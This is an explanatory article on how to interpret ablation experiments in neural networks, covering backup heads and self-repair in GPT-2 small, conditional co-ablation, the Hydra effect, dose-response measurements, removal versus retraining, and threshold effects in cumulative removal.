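In the intact network q is 1, so the term containing b vanishes and the score is 10 with or without the backup. Removing the irrelevant component doesn't change the score either, because n doesn't appear in the formula. Gradient-based methods measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each activation. That response is 10(1 − q) for b, which is 0 here, and it is also 0 for n. The two components have the same activation, removal loss and gradient, so any method that uses only these three quantities must rate them equally.

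Once the primary is gone, q is 0 and the score becomes 10b. Removing the backup now lowers the score from 10 to 0, and removing the irrelevant component still doesn't change it.

The proof covers only what a researcher can measure about each component separately. Researchers may still be able to find a backup in the intact network by other means, such as looking at what a head attends to or which heads tend to be active together. Both methods are informative in GPT-2 small, where the backups are not completely inactive before ablation.

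### Conditional co-ablation

The proof suggests a method, which Gong and colleagues call conditional co-ablation: measure the effect of removing each candidate twice, before and after removing the primary components, and look for growth. Let P be the set of primaries. For a candidate u, let d(u) be the change in the logits when u is removed from the intact network, and d(u | P) the change when u is removed after P has gone. The score is

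$$\text{growth}(u) = E\bigl[d(u \mid P)\bigr] - E\bigl[d(u)\bigr]$$

The function E measures the size of a change in the logits:

$$E[d] = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(d_i - \bar d)^2, \qquad \bar d = \sum_i p_i\, d_i$$

Here i runs over all possible next tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the intact network gives to token i. E is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by these probabilities. If a removal changes every logit by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and E is zero. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so E also includes effects unrelated to choosing between two names.

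Subtracting the second term removes the importance a head already had, so a head whose effect is the same with or without the primaries scores zero, however large that effect is. The change from d(u) to d(u | P) exactly equals the sum of all interactions that involve u and at least one primary. With three primaries, each candidate has seven such interactions. Two removals per candidate measure their sum without computing each one separately.

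Gong and colleagues applied the method to the name movers, using zero ablation and 96 prompts from one template. The intact logit margin was 2.57, and the losses from it were as follows.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The separate losses roughly predict the joint loss within each group, but when both groups are removed, the joint loss is 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses. Removing the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 if the name movers are intact and by 1.02 if they have already been removed. About half of the original margin remains even after all eleven heads are removed.

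The backups explain only part of the compensation. In the intact network, the name movers added 2.52 directly to the margin. After their removal, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39. The backups supplied slightly less than half of the combined increase. Some of the rest may come from counterweights rather than backup. These are heads that had opposed the name movers' signal and opposed it less after the removal.

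### How well the method finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked how high the eight known backup heads placed. They report the result as ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

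| Ranking method | State of the network | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based importance score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | Name movers gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect | Both | 0.941 |

The 8 backups and 133 other heads form 1,064 pairs, so a ROC-AUC of 0.941 means that the backup ranks higher in about 1,001 of them. ROC-AUC can make a ranking look better than it is when there are few heads to find. The top eight heads in the growth ranking included four of the eight backups, and the top twenty included about six. This is still far better than the best gradient-based score, which put no backups in its top eight.

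Comparing the intact state with the state after removal seems to matter more than how the effect is measured. Gradient-based scores also reached 0.938 when the researchers subtracted the intact value from the value after removal. The growth ranking scored between 0.961 and 0.974 under mean, resample and random Gaussian replacement.

These heads back up the name movers in particular, and don't simply become more important after any equally serious damage. To test this, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage their removal caused, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the network. Using these sets as the primaries in place of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

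Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers, which favors any method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list using only the intact network. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little to the output. They found five, three of them already known as backups. On this list, ranking by growth scored 0.983 and ranking by separate removal 0.444.

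The comparison with intact-network methods looks less one-sided when it includes measures that relate heads to one another. Without any removal, ranking heads by how closely the strength of their output varies with that of the name movers scored 0.93 on the original list. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name scored 0.96, though this requires knowing what a name mover does. The 0.665 score therefore does not show that the intact network contains little evidence of its backups.

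Such evidence can identify candidates without showing that their response maintains performance. To test that, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact network. The backups could still make their original contribution but couldn't increase it, and the margin fell by a further 0.57. Fixing instead the outputs of the eight heads with the highest growth scores lowered it by 0.90. Fixing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a large spread between runs.

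The evidence beyond this circuit is thinner. GPT-2 small is the only model with an established list of backup heads. In twelve further tests on four kinds of heads, growth scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head carried. The method also requires knowing in advance which components are the primaries, so it can find the backups of a known circuit but doesn't solve Mueller's harder problem of finding duplicates when removing components separately gives no clue where to start.

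### What a removal loss of zero establishes

Suppose an experiment finds that removing component A costs nothing. In terms of joint losses, L(A) = 0. For A to be idle, removing it would have to make no difference in any state of the network:

$$L(M \cup \{A\}) = L(M) \quad \text{for every set } M \text{ of other components}$$

The experiment checks this only for the empty set, when nothing else has been removed. There are too many other sets to test them all, but one counterexample refutes the claim. Each of the eight backups might have looked dispensable in the intact network, but after the name movers were removed, together they contributed 1.02 points of margin.

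If removing a component doesn't change the score, that isn't by itself evidence of redundancy, where another component supplies what was removed. The component may have nothing to do with the task. It may help on half of the prompts and do equal harm on the other half, so that the average doesn't change. If the score is accuracy, a removal can halve the margin on every prompt without changing any answers. A mean ablation may also have preserved the part of the component's output that mattered.

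To support a claim of redundancy, a researcher needs to show that removing some set M makes A matter, and that A then supplies what M used to supply. The second step is necessary because A might have become important for another reason, such as the damaged network depending on every remaining part. For the backup name movers, the evidence includes the name they attend to, the growth in their direct contribution to the right answer, and the further loss when researchers prevented that growth.

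Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed the task well when they removed any one of the eleven MLP blocks after the first, but could not perform it when they removed all eleven. The blocks therefore can't all be idle, but this result doesn't establish that they are redundant. They might be backups for one another, or each might contribute a small amount, so that removing one does little harm but removing all eleven makes the model fail. In the second case their effects could be perfectly additive, with no redundancy. A first step towards distinguishing these possibilities would be to compare the sum of the eleven individual drops in performance with the drop from removing all eleven together.

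## Several routes to the output

Redundancy makes a removal loss smaller than the component's contribution because other parts of the network can supply what it supplied. The two can also differ without redundancy, because every later component may respond to the removed component's output, giving it several routes to the answer at once.

### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is what it contributes straight to the output. Its total effect also includes its influence on the output through later components. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

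Suppose a head writes +3 to the logit margin. A later component opposes it and contributes −2, and everything else contributes +4, so the margin is 5. When an experimenter removes the head, the later component has less to oppose and relaxes to −0.5. The margin is now 3.5, and the measured loss is

$$(3 - 2 + 4) - (0 - 0.5 + 4) = 1.5$$

The head's direct effect is 3, but the removal loss is only 1.5. The loss is smaller because a later component acts as a counterweight, opposing the head's signal in the intact network and opposing it less when that signal is gone. No other component has taken over the head's function.

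Other kinds of later component change the loss differently. A relay passes the head's signal on in the same direction, so it contributes less after the head is removed. The head's direct effect is 3 in each row of the table.

| Later component | Its contribution, head intact | Its contribution, head removed | Removal loss of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not react | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| Counterweight | −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
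| Backup | +0.5 | +2 | 1.5 |
| Relay | +2 | +0.5 | 4.5 |

The counterweight and the backup produce the same loss because each contributes 1.5 more after the removal. We can distinguish them only by their contributions in the intact network.

The final normalisation can change the loss even if no later component reacts. It divides the stream by a measure of its size, so if removing the head shrinks the stream, the divisor is smaller and whatever remains is scaled up. If the head writes +3 and the other contributions sum to +4, a 10 per cent increase in scale turns the 4 into 4.4. The margin then falls from 7 to 4.4, a loss of 2.6 instead of 3.

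In GPT-2 small, direct effects and removal losses can rank groups of heads in opposite orders. Gong and colleagues found that the three name movers directly added 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28. Removing the heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name lowered it by 1.31. Those heads affect the output mostly through later components, and they belong to a group of 133 heads whose direct contributions sum to −0.77.

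### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the direct and total effects of every layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the token the model rated most likely. To measure a layer's direct effect, they converted its output into logits, with the final normalisation fixed at its value from the intact run. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements.

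For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since a removal eliminates the layer's own contribution and may also deprive later layers of information they need. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer and measured the direct effects of all the others again. In their examples, which include the removal of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than before, seemingly as a backup, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones. Some MLP layers also seem to have been partly offsetting the removed layer, because they had been lowering the top token's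 logit and lowered it less once the attention layer no longer raised it.

The model showed compensation even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as a possible cause of the compensation in GPT-2 small.

Researchers now call it self-repair when a network's remaining parts offset some of the damage from an ablation within the same run, without retraining. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it on general text instead of a single task. As Ahmad and colleagues summarise the results, part of the repair came from the final normalisation and part from small sets of late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

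### How much each route repairs

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair among these routes. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John and removed retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, much as the name movers do. Among the later components they singled out copy-suppression heads, which attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. The loss H then splits exactly:

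$$H = D - R - B - N$$

D is the direct contribution that the removed heads no longer make. R is the drop in suppression from the copy-suppression heads, B is the net rise in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of renormalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small, the researchers removed the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions. The repair restored 0.97 points of margin, with 0.51 from B, 0.32 from R and about 0.14 from renormalisation. The copy-suppression heads had lowered the margin by only 0.41 in the intact network, which limits how much of it their relaxing can restore. B kept growing as the researchers removed more heads, and from twenty heads onward it was at least twice R.

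Gupta and colleagues call B the backup response. B sums over everything outside the two named groups, so it would also include any counterweight that their test for copy suppression missed.

They then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. Removing ten heads damages some models more than others, so they adjusted the removals to take away about 0.8 points of direct contribution in each. They also repeated each experiment with the responding heads frozen at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not react. The table shows results for four of the models.

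| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Loss | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and copy suppression frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Removing the heads raised the margin in the two smallest models. Treating the loss as the heads' share of the margin would therefore make that share negative, even though these heads directly add 0.8 to the margin. In the 12B model, the margin fell by about two thirds of the removed contribution.

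One reason for the difference is that the smaller models have more suppression to release. The copy-suppression heads lower the margin by about 1.1 points at 410M parameters, a quarter of its intact value, but by only 0.2 points, or 5 per cent, at 12B. The trend is uneven at intermediate sizes, and all the sentences come from templates. Still, the loss from removing a head in a small model seems a poor guide to the loss from removing a comparable head in a large one.

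The frozen runs also show that the rise in a head's direct contribution doesn't measure how much performance depends on that rise. In the 1B model, the attention heads outside the two named groups contributed 1.11 more after the removal, and almost all of the positive response came from one head. Freezing that head raised the loss by 0.10. In the 2.8B model, the net rise was 0.09, but freezing the responding heads raised the loss by 0.84. A responding head's total effect can differ from its direct effect because later components react to it.

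Renormalisation seems to be a minor but not negligible route in these experiments. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scale of every normalisation step at its intact value, the backup name movers kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked to renormalisation. However, they swapped a signal for its opposite instead of deleting it, and a swap does not necessarily shrink the stream as a deletion does.

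### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They think the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were opposing the signal all along, and that the ablation only reduces this opposition. To test this, they varied the signal in steps, because comparing the intact network with a single ablated state can't show whether the response is gradual or sudden.

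The signal came from the one or two neurons that they credit with just over half of each model's true-or-false judgement. If a neuron's activation is a on a statement and a′ on the partner statement with the opposite answer, a dose λ sets it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0 its activation is midway between its values for the two statements in the pair, so it carries no information about which one is the input. At λ = −1 it has its activation for the other statement, which is a full swap.

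At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component supported the right answer. They replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, computed at the matching dose, and recorded the fall in the margin. For a later component r, this contribution came close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The constant *own* is the component's contribution when the earlier neurons carry no signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to them. Ahmad and colleagues call the component a relay if γ is positive and a counterweight if γ is negative.

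One late neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an own value of about −1.79 and a γ of about −1.16. The fitted line puts its contribution at −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the signal removed and −0.63 after a full swap. Removing the signal would raise its contribution by 1.16, which could look like compensation, although the contribution counts against the right answer at all three doses.

Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions because their outputs make words such as "true" and "false" more or less likely, so the proportions don't describe the network as a whole. The test also shows only that the 68 responses have a slope, and separate evidence is needed to show that they are linear.

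Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the response at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 per cent of the component's range. They explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. A curve with one bend had about a sixth of the lines' weighted squared error. The response is therefore smooth and nearly straight, with a small measurable bend. It levels off beyond a full swap, so the straight line applies only within the range of activations that the paired statements produce.

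The strength of the response also correlated with how well the earlier neuron's output vector aligns with the later component's input weights (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). This suggests the coupling is part of the trained network, not an artifact of the experiment. The alignment doesn't predict whether a component is a relay or a counterweight, and it correlates with the component's contribution in the intact network about as well as it does with γ.

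Conventional ablations fall at different points on this axis. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 5. Setting the activation to zero is then a dose of −5 on the true statement, which is far beyond a full swap, and a dose of +5 on the false statement, which exaggerates the normal signal. If the activations were 1 and −1, setting them to zero would remove the signal exactly.

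Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 if the reference set is balanced, but the dose can be large when the two activations in a pair are close together. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, its magnitude reached 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of statements roughly amounts to randomly leaving the signal intact or swapping it.

### Does half the signal cause half the loss?

According to the dose claim, it does. The claim can be exactly true while the loss is far from the component's direct effect. In the earlier example, let s be the head's strength, from 0 to 1. The head writes 3s. If the counterweight responds in proportion, it contributes −0.5 − 1.5s, and the margin is

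$$3s + (-0.5 - 1.5s) + 4 = 3.5 + 1.5s$$

Halving the head's strength causes a loss of 0.75, half the loss of 1.5 from removing it entirely. The response is a straight line, but its slope is half the head's direct effect. A loss proportional to the amount removed is therefore no evidence that the loss measures what the component contributes.

Gong and colleagues weakened the three name movers of GPT-2 small in steps by scaling down their outputs. At each step they also removed the known backups one at a time. The last column gives the average extra loss from removing one backup.

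| Strength of the name movers | Logit margin | Loss so far | Fraction of full loss | Extra loss from removing a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.583 | 0 | 0% | 0.047 |
| 75% | 2.502 | 0.081 | 36% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.142 | 63% | 0.076 |
| 25% | 2.398 | 0.185 | 82% | 0.090 |
| 0% | 2.357 | 0.226 | 100% | 0.104 |

The margin falls smoothly. The dose claim is still only roughly right, since the first quarter of the weakening lowers the margin by 0.081 and the last quarter by 0.041. The full loss of 0.226 is about 9 per cent of the 2.52 points that the name movers write directly, because the rest of the network offsets most of this large change. Someone who saw only the smooth decline could reasonably conclude that the three heads were weak.

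Such offsetting can occur without ablation. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at 4-bit precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads kept running. Their direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

### Standing opposition or recruited backups

Ahmad and colleagues describe compensation as the release of an opposition that already exists in the intact network. Gong and colleagues describe it as the activation of backups that were dormant until the removal. Some measurements fit both descriptions, though the two sound incompatible.

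In the ideal backup example from the previous section, the score was 10[q + (1 − q)b], where q is the strength of the primary component, from 0 to 1, and b is that of the backup. Removing the backup lowers the score by 10(1 − q), which is 0 in the intact network, 2.5 when the primary is at three quarters of its strength, and 10 when the primary is gone. This loss grows linearly as the primary weakens. Its slope against the primary's strength is therefore negative, so Ahmad and colleagues' definition would classify the backup as a counterweight, although it never opposes anything.

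A straight line is therefore evidence against a component that switches on only past some threshold, but not against a backup. To tell a backup from a component that opposes the right answer, a researcher has to measure the component's contribution in the intact network.

Gong and colleagues' partial removals are some evidence against a switch, because the extra loss from removing a backup grows by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step, starting with the first. But these figures average over eight heads and many prompts. If each head switched on at a different strength on each prompt, the average could rise as smoothly. Settling the question would require dose curves for single heads on single prompts.

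GPT-2 small seems to contain both components that contribute positively and components that contribute negatively. As a group, the eight backups support the right answer in the intact network, and they support it more strongly once the name movers are removed. When Ahmad and colleagues applied their dose method to this circuit, using two of the name movers as the source of the signal, seven of the ten later heads they could test had reliably negative slopes. The steepest was −0.89, for copy-suppression head 10.7, and the next steepest was −0.13. Five of the seven are known backups. Their negative slopes mean that they contribute more as the name movers weaken, which both accounts predict.

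Head 10.6 is harder to classify. Gong and colleagues present it as a clear case of a dormant backup, since its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zero all three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it, but they swapped only two of the name movers and measured a total effect, so the results don't contradict each other. Applying both measures under the same intervention would be an easy way to find out whether the head responds.

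Gupta and colleagues tested how the signal travels by blocking the retrieval heads' output only where it entered certain later heads, rather than removing the retrieval heads altogether. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less under this block, so they respond directly to the retrieval heads' output. The backup heads had contributed more after a full removal, but under the block their contributions hardly changed or fell slightly, so they seem to respond to changes elsewhere in the network.

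That result doesn't rule out a standing coupling, because a signal can reach a head through an intermediary. Ahmad and colleagues found such a case in head 11.10, whose curved response to the name movers became nearly straight when they also controlled head 10.7. But the result does make a single explanation less convincing. Releasing suppression and increasing support have different triggers in the Pythia models, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't exclude a component that is uncoupled in the intact network and becomes active only after an ablation. The evidence best supports the narrower conclusion that much of what looks like compensation is released suppression, and that the known backups in GPT-2 small respond gradually, at least on average.

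### Removal and retraining

Counterweights and backups make the loss from an ablation smaller than the component's direct effect. An ablation can also lead us to attribute to one component something that belongs to the whole network. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, gives an example from convolutional networks that label every position in a long sequence, such as a genome segment. A convolution covers only a limited window around each position, so designers add long-range blocks to widen it.

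Some of these networks contain normalisation layers that compute an average and a spread over the whole sequence and apply them to every position, which gives each position a summary of the entire input. Any single distant position has a tiny effect, but the effects add up. When labels come in long runs, this summary can replace most of the information a wider window would provide.

Each long-range block contains its own normalisation layers, so removing the block from a trained network cuts part of this shared path along with the convolutions. To see how much the shared path matters, Tian compared the accuracy lost by removing the long-range blocks from a trained network with the accuracy lost by training a new network without them. On simulated genomes, removing the blocks lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points and training without them lowered it by 4.2, a ratio of 8.3. On real human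 genomes, the losses were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1.

Parts of a network adapt to one another during training, so some gap between the two performance losses would be normal even without a shared path. Tian estimated the size of that ordinary gap by changing only the normalisation, at one level of difficulty.

| Normalisation | Summary of the whole sequence when the network is in use | Cost by removal (points) | Cost by retraining (points) | Ratio |
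|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Each position separately | no | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Batch | no | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| Instance | yes | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Group | yes | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Removing the blocks reduces performance by a similar amount in every row, so removal alone doesn't reveal the shared path. The reduction that remains after retraining differs sharply. A new network can make up for the missing blocks only if it has a whole-sequence summary, in which case it recovers nearly all the lost performance through its remaining normalisation layers.

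The two methods can also show different trends. In a version of the experiment that removed fewer blocks, the ablated network kept 79 per cent of its above-chance accuracy on the easiest task and 28 per cent on the hardest, which would suggest that harder tasks depend much more on long-range blocks. The difference was much smaller in the retrained networks, which kept 97 and 90 per cent.

Retraining is not simply a more accurate ablation, because it answers a different question. Write θ for the weights of the network trained with component A, and θ′ for the weights of a network trained from the start without it. The two costs are

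$$\text{removal cost} = v_{\theta}(N) - v_{\theta}(N \text{ without } A)$$

$$\text{retraining cost} = v_{\theta}(N) - v_{\theta'}(N \text{ without } A)$$

Removing A from a trained network measures how much performance drops when the other parts, which learned to work with A, operate without it. Retraining without A measures how much worse the design performs when A is never available during training. An engineer deciding whether to include a block in the next model needs the retraining result. That result can't show a researcher how a particular trained model reaches its answers, because the retrained network θ′ may have learned another method. A component can be indispensable to the trained network but unnecessary in the design, and neither measurement alone gives the component's share of the network's performance.

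If an ablation might cut a shared path, Tian recommends repeating the comparison with a network that normalises each position separately, which takes one more training run. If the result changes, the original figure included the effect of cutting the shared path.

This path doesn't exist in ordinary transformers, which normalise each token separately. Tian's results also depend on the same label repeating many times in a row, and they come from three training runs per condition. Other ablations can also remove more than the named component. For example, Borobia and colleagues removed feed-forward parts along with Qwen's linear attention.

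## Thresholds and cumulative removal

The amount claim predicts that removing twice as many components causes twice the loss. Researchers test it by cumulative ablation, removing more and more of a network and plotting the score against the number of components removed. Brain researchers made the same claim long before it was applied to artificial networks, and their dispute over it shows why a straight line is hard to interpret.

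### Mass action

The American psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run a maze, damaged part of their cerebral cortex and tested whether they still knew the way. One of his experiments used 19 rats with damage to between 14 and 50 per cent of the cortex, according to *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, a history of the debate that followed. Lashley concluded that a complex ability declines in proportion to how much cortex is missing, wherever the damage lies, and he called this mass action. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* notes that Pierre Flourens had proposed a similar principle in 1824. According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, Lashley even speculated that behaviour might hardly change if someone could slice off the cortex, rotate it 180 degrees and let the severed fibres reconnect at random.

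The main objection is that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements. If each sense depends on a different region, a large lesion will damage more of them than a small one. Suppose four senses each occupy a quarter of the cortex and contribute 25 points to the maze score, spread evenly across that quarter. A lesion covering 10 per cent of the cortex then lowers the score by 10 points wherever it lies, as mass action predicts, even though each region serves a different sense. Equal losses therefore show only that equal amounts of tissue contribute equally to the score.

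Large lesions tend to affect the senses. In 1937 Yu-Chuan Tsang removed half the cortex of infant rats in four ways, and all four impaired their field of vision, according to *Looking at nerves, seeing the mind*, a study of his work. Tsang took this as support for Lashley, because it suggested that each region has a general function besides its local one. The finding is consistent with either sensory loss or the loss of a general function, and a maze score can't distinguish between them. In notes quoted in *The Influence of “Background Theories”*, Lashley called the maze habit "an extremely complex thing", which is a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of one ability.

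A language model's average score on ordinary text has the same problem. It depends on grammar, factual recall, copying and many other abilities, so it could fall steadily as they fail one by one.

### Thresholds and averages

The amount claim fails badly in a k-of-n system, where the task succeeds as long as at least k of the n components are intact. Suppose any three of five components are enough and success scores 10. The first two removals leave the score unchanged and the third lowers it to 0, whereas the amount claim predicts a loss of 2 points each time. A researcher who removed each component alone, and then every pair, would find no loss in any of the 15 experiments.

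Averaging can hide such thresholds. Suppose that a test has ten items, and that the first fails after one removal, the second after two, and so on. Average accuracy then falls in a straight line from 100 per cent to zero over ten removals, even though each item fails abruptly. In general, if no item recovers, average accuracy after m removals is 1 − F(m), where F(m) is the fraction of items that have failed by then. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how the thresholds are spread across the items. A straight line can come from an even spread, and a sudden drop from thresholds that lie close together.

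Averaging over random orders of removal can be just as misleading. Take a network of ten components in which one does all the work. After m removals in random order, the chance that this component is still intact is 1 − m/10, so the average over many orders is again a straight line. The same holds for any network whose components add. If component i supplies wᵢ points, then

$$\text{average loss after } m \text{ removals} = \frac{m}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

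however unequal the contributions are. A straight average curve is therefore compatible with a single component doing everything, with ten equal components, and with items that fail all at once. Plotting each item and each order separately would tell these cases apart, and usually requires no further experiments.

### The order of removal

When components contribute unequally, the order of removal can create an apparent threshold. Suppose that four components add 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to a network's score, with no interactions between them. Removing the largest first takes the score from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0, which looks like early damage that levels off. Removing the smallest first from the same network gives 9, 7, 4 and 0, which looks like a robust network that suddenly fails.

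Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that the order in which neurons are removed can reverse a conclusion. They trained small, fully connected networks to classify images. To rank the neurons, they reduced each neuron's output to on or off and calculated its mutual information with the image's class, which measures how much knowing the output lowers uncertainty about the class. They then zeroed the neurons cumulatively, starting with the least informative.

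In a digit-recognition network, the effect of removing informative neurons depended on whether neurons were ranked within each layer or across the whole network. When each layer was ranked separately, removing the most informative neurons mostly did the most damage. When all the neurons were ranked together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random, which, taken alone, seems to show that informative neurons matter less than uninformative ones.

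The reversal occurs because first-layer neurons detect general features, which individually carry little information about the class but which the second layer depends on. Second-layer neurons are individually informative and highly redundant. When neurons are ranked across the whole network, the first ones removed are therefore mostly from the first layer, and the curve mixes the effect of information with the effect of depth. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The within-layer pattern was clear in networks with ReLU activations but weaker in those with sigmoid activations, so it isn't a general law either.

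Amjad and colleagues also found that the number of neurons that suffice can differ greatly from the number that must be removed to destroy performance. In the last hidden layer of a network trained on small colour photographs, the 100 most informative of 500 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250, starting with those same 100, to destroy the network's ability to classify. In the layer before it, about 70 neurons were active. Removing those 70 destroyed performance and removing all the others had a negligible effect, so both experiments gave the same number for that layer. Anyone who claims that a layer "needs" a certain number of neurons should therefore say which experiment the number comes from.

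Ranking neurons individually can also completely miss neurons that matter in combination. Suppose the class is 1 exactly when one of two on-off neurons is on and the other is off, but each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the class. A cumulative ablation that starts at the bottom of the ranking would remove both neurons early and severely impair a network that depends on them.

### Thresholds made by the metric

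The choice of score can make a linear decline look nonlinear. In the next example, each removal lowers the logit margin between two answers by exactly 3, so the amount claim is true of the margin. The other columns are calculated from the margin. If the margin is M, the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᴹ).

| Components removed | Margin | Probability of the right answer | Correct? | Perplexity |
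|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | .998 | yes | 1.002 |
| 1 | 3 | .953 | yes | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0 | .500 | tie | 2.0 |
| 3 | −3 | .047 | no | 21 |
| 4 | −6 | .002 | no | 404 |

The first removal halves the margin, but the probability falls by less than five points and the answer doesn't change. Accuracy stays perfect until the margin reaches zero. The threshold in the accuracy column marks where the model starts giving wrong answers, but it doesn't show that anything in the network changed abruptly.

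Perplexity bends the line in another way, because it exponentiates the average loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position t of a text T tokens long. In the table there is only one token, so perplexity is 1/p. It barely moves at first, but the third removal multiplies it by about 10 and the fourth by about 19. On an ordinary axis the curve would look like a sudden collapse, even though all four components contribute equally and add.

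A raw logit can also mislead, because the final normalisation can make every logit rise together after a removal. In some of the models Oskin tested, the correct token's logit and its margin over the highest-scoring alternative moved in opposite directions in up to 45 per cent of cases. The margin avoids this problem because a shift common to all logits cancels out. To find out whether a threshold lies in the network, researchers should therefore look at the margin, or at least take the logarithm of perplexity.

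### A few critical neurons

That test is useful for a result in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It reports that zeroing a handful of neurons can destroy a large language model's ability to produce language, and that the collapse comes as a "sharp phase transition".

Qin and colleagues searched for critical neurons in two stages. First, they added random noise to the model's representation of a 30-token Wikipedia passage, repeated this 100 times, and ranked every neuron by how much its activation changed on average. Then they zeroed the top neuron, the top two, the top three and so on, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons, depending on the model. In the models whose layers they mapped, most of the critical neurons were in the down-projection, the last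 step of an MLP block, which writes the block's result into the residual stream.

The main illustration is a 70-billion-parameter model answering the question "What is the capital of France?" The model gave "Paris" a probability of .738 with one critical neuron zeroed, .457 with two, and .000005 with three, at which point 30,697 tokens were more likely than "Paris".

Part of any such drop could come from converting margins to probabilities. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), undo that conversion. They are about 1.0 after one removal, −0.2 after two and −12.2 after three. The second removal lowers them by 1.2 and the third by 12.0, so the conversion doesn't explain the jump in this example.

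Qin and colleagues also zeroed every subset of the four critical neurons in two smaller models. The table gives their perplexities for Llama-3.2-1B and the implied increases in loss, each calculated as the logarithm of the perplexity after zeroing divided by the intact model's perplexity.

| Neurons zeroed | Perplexity | Added loss, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
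| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.39 |

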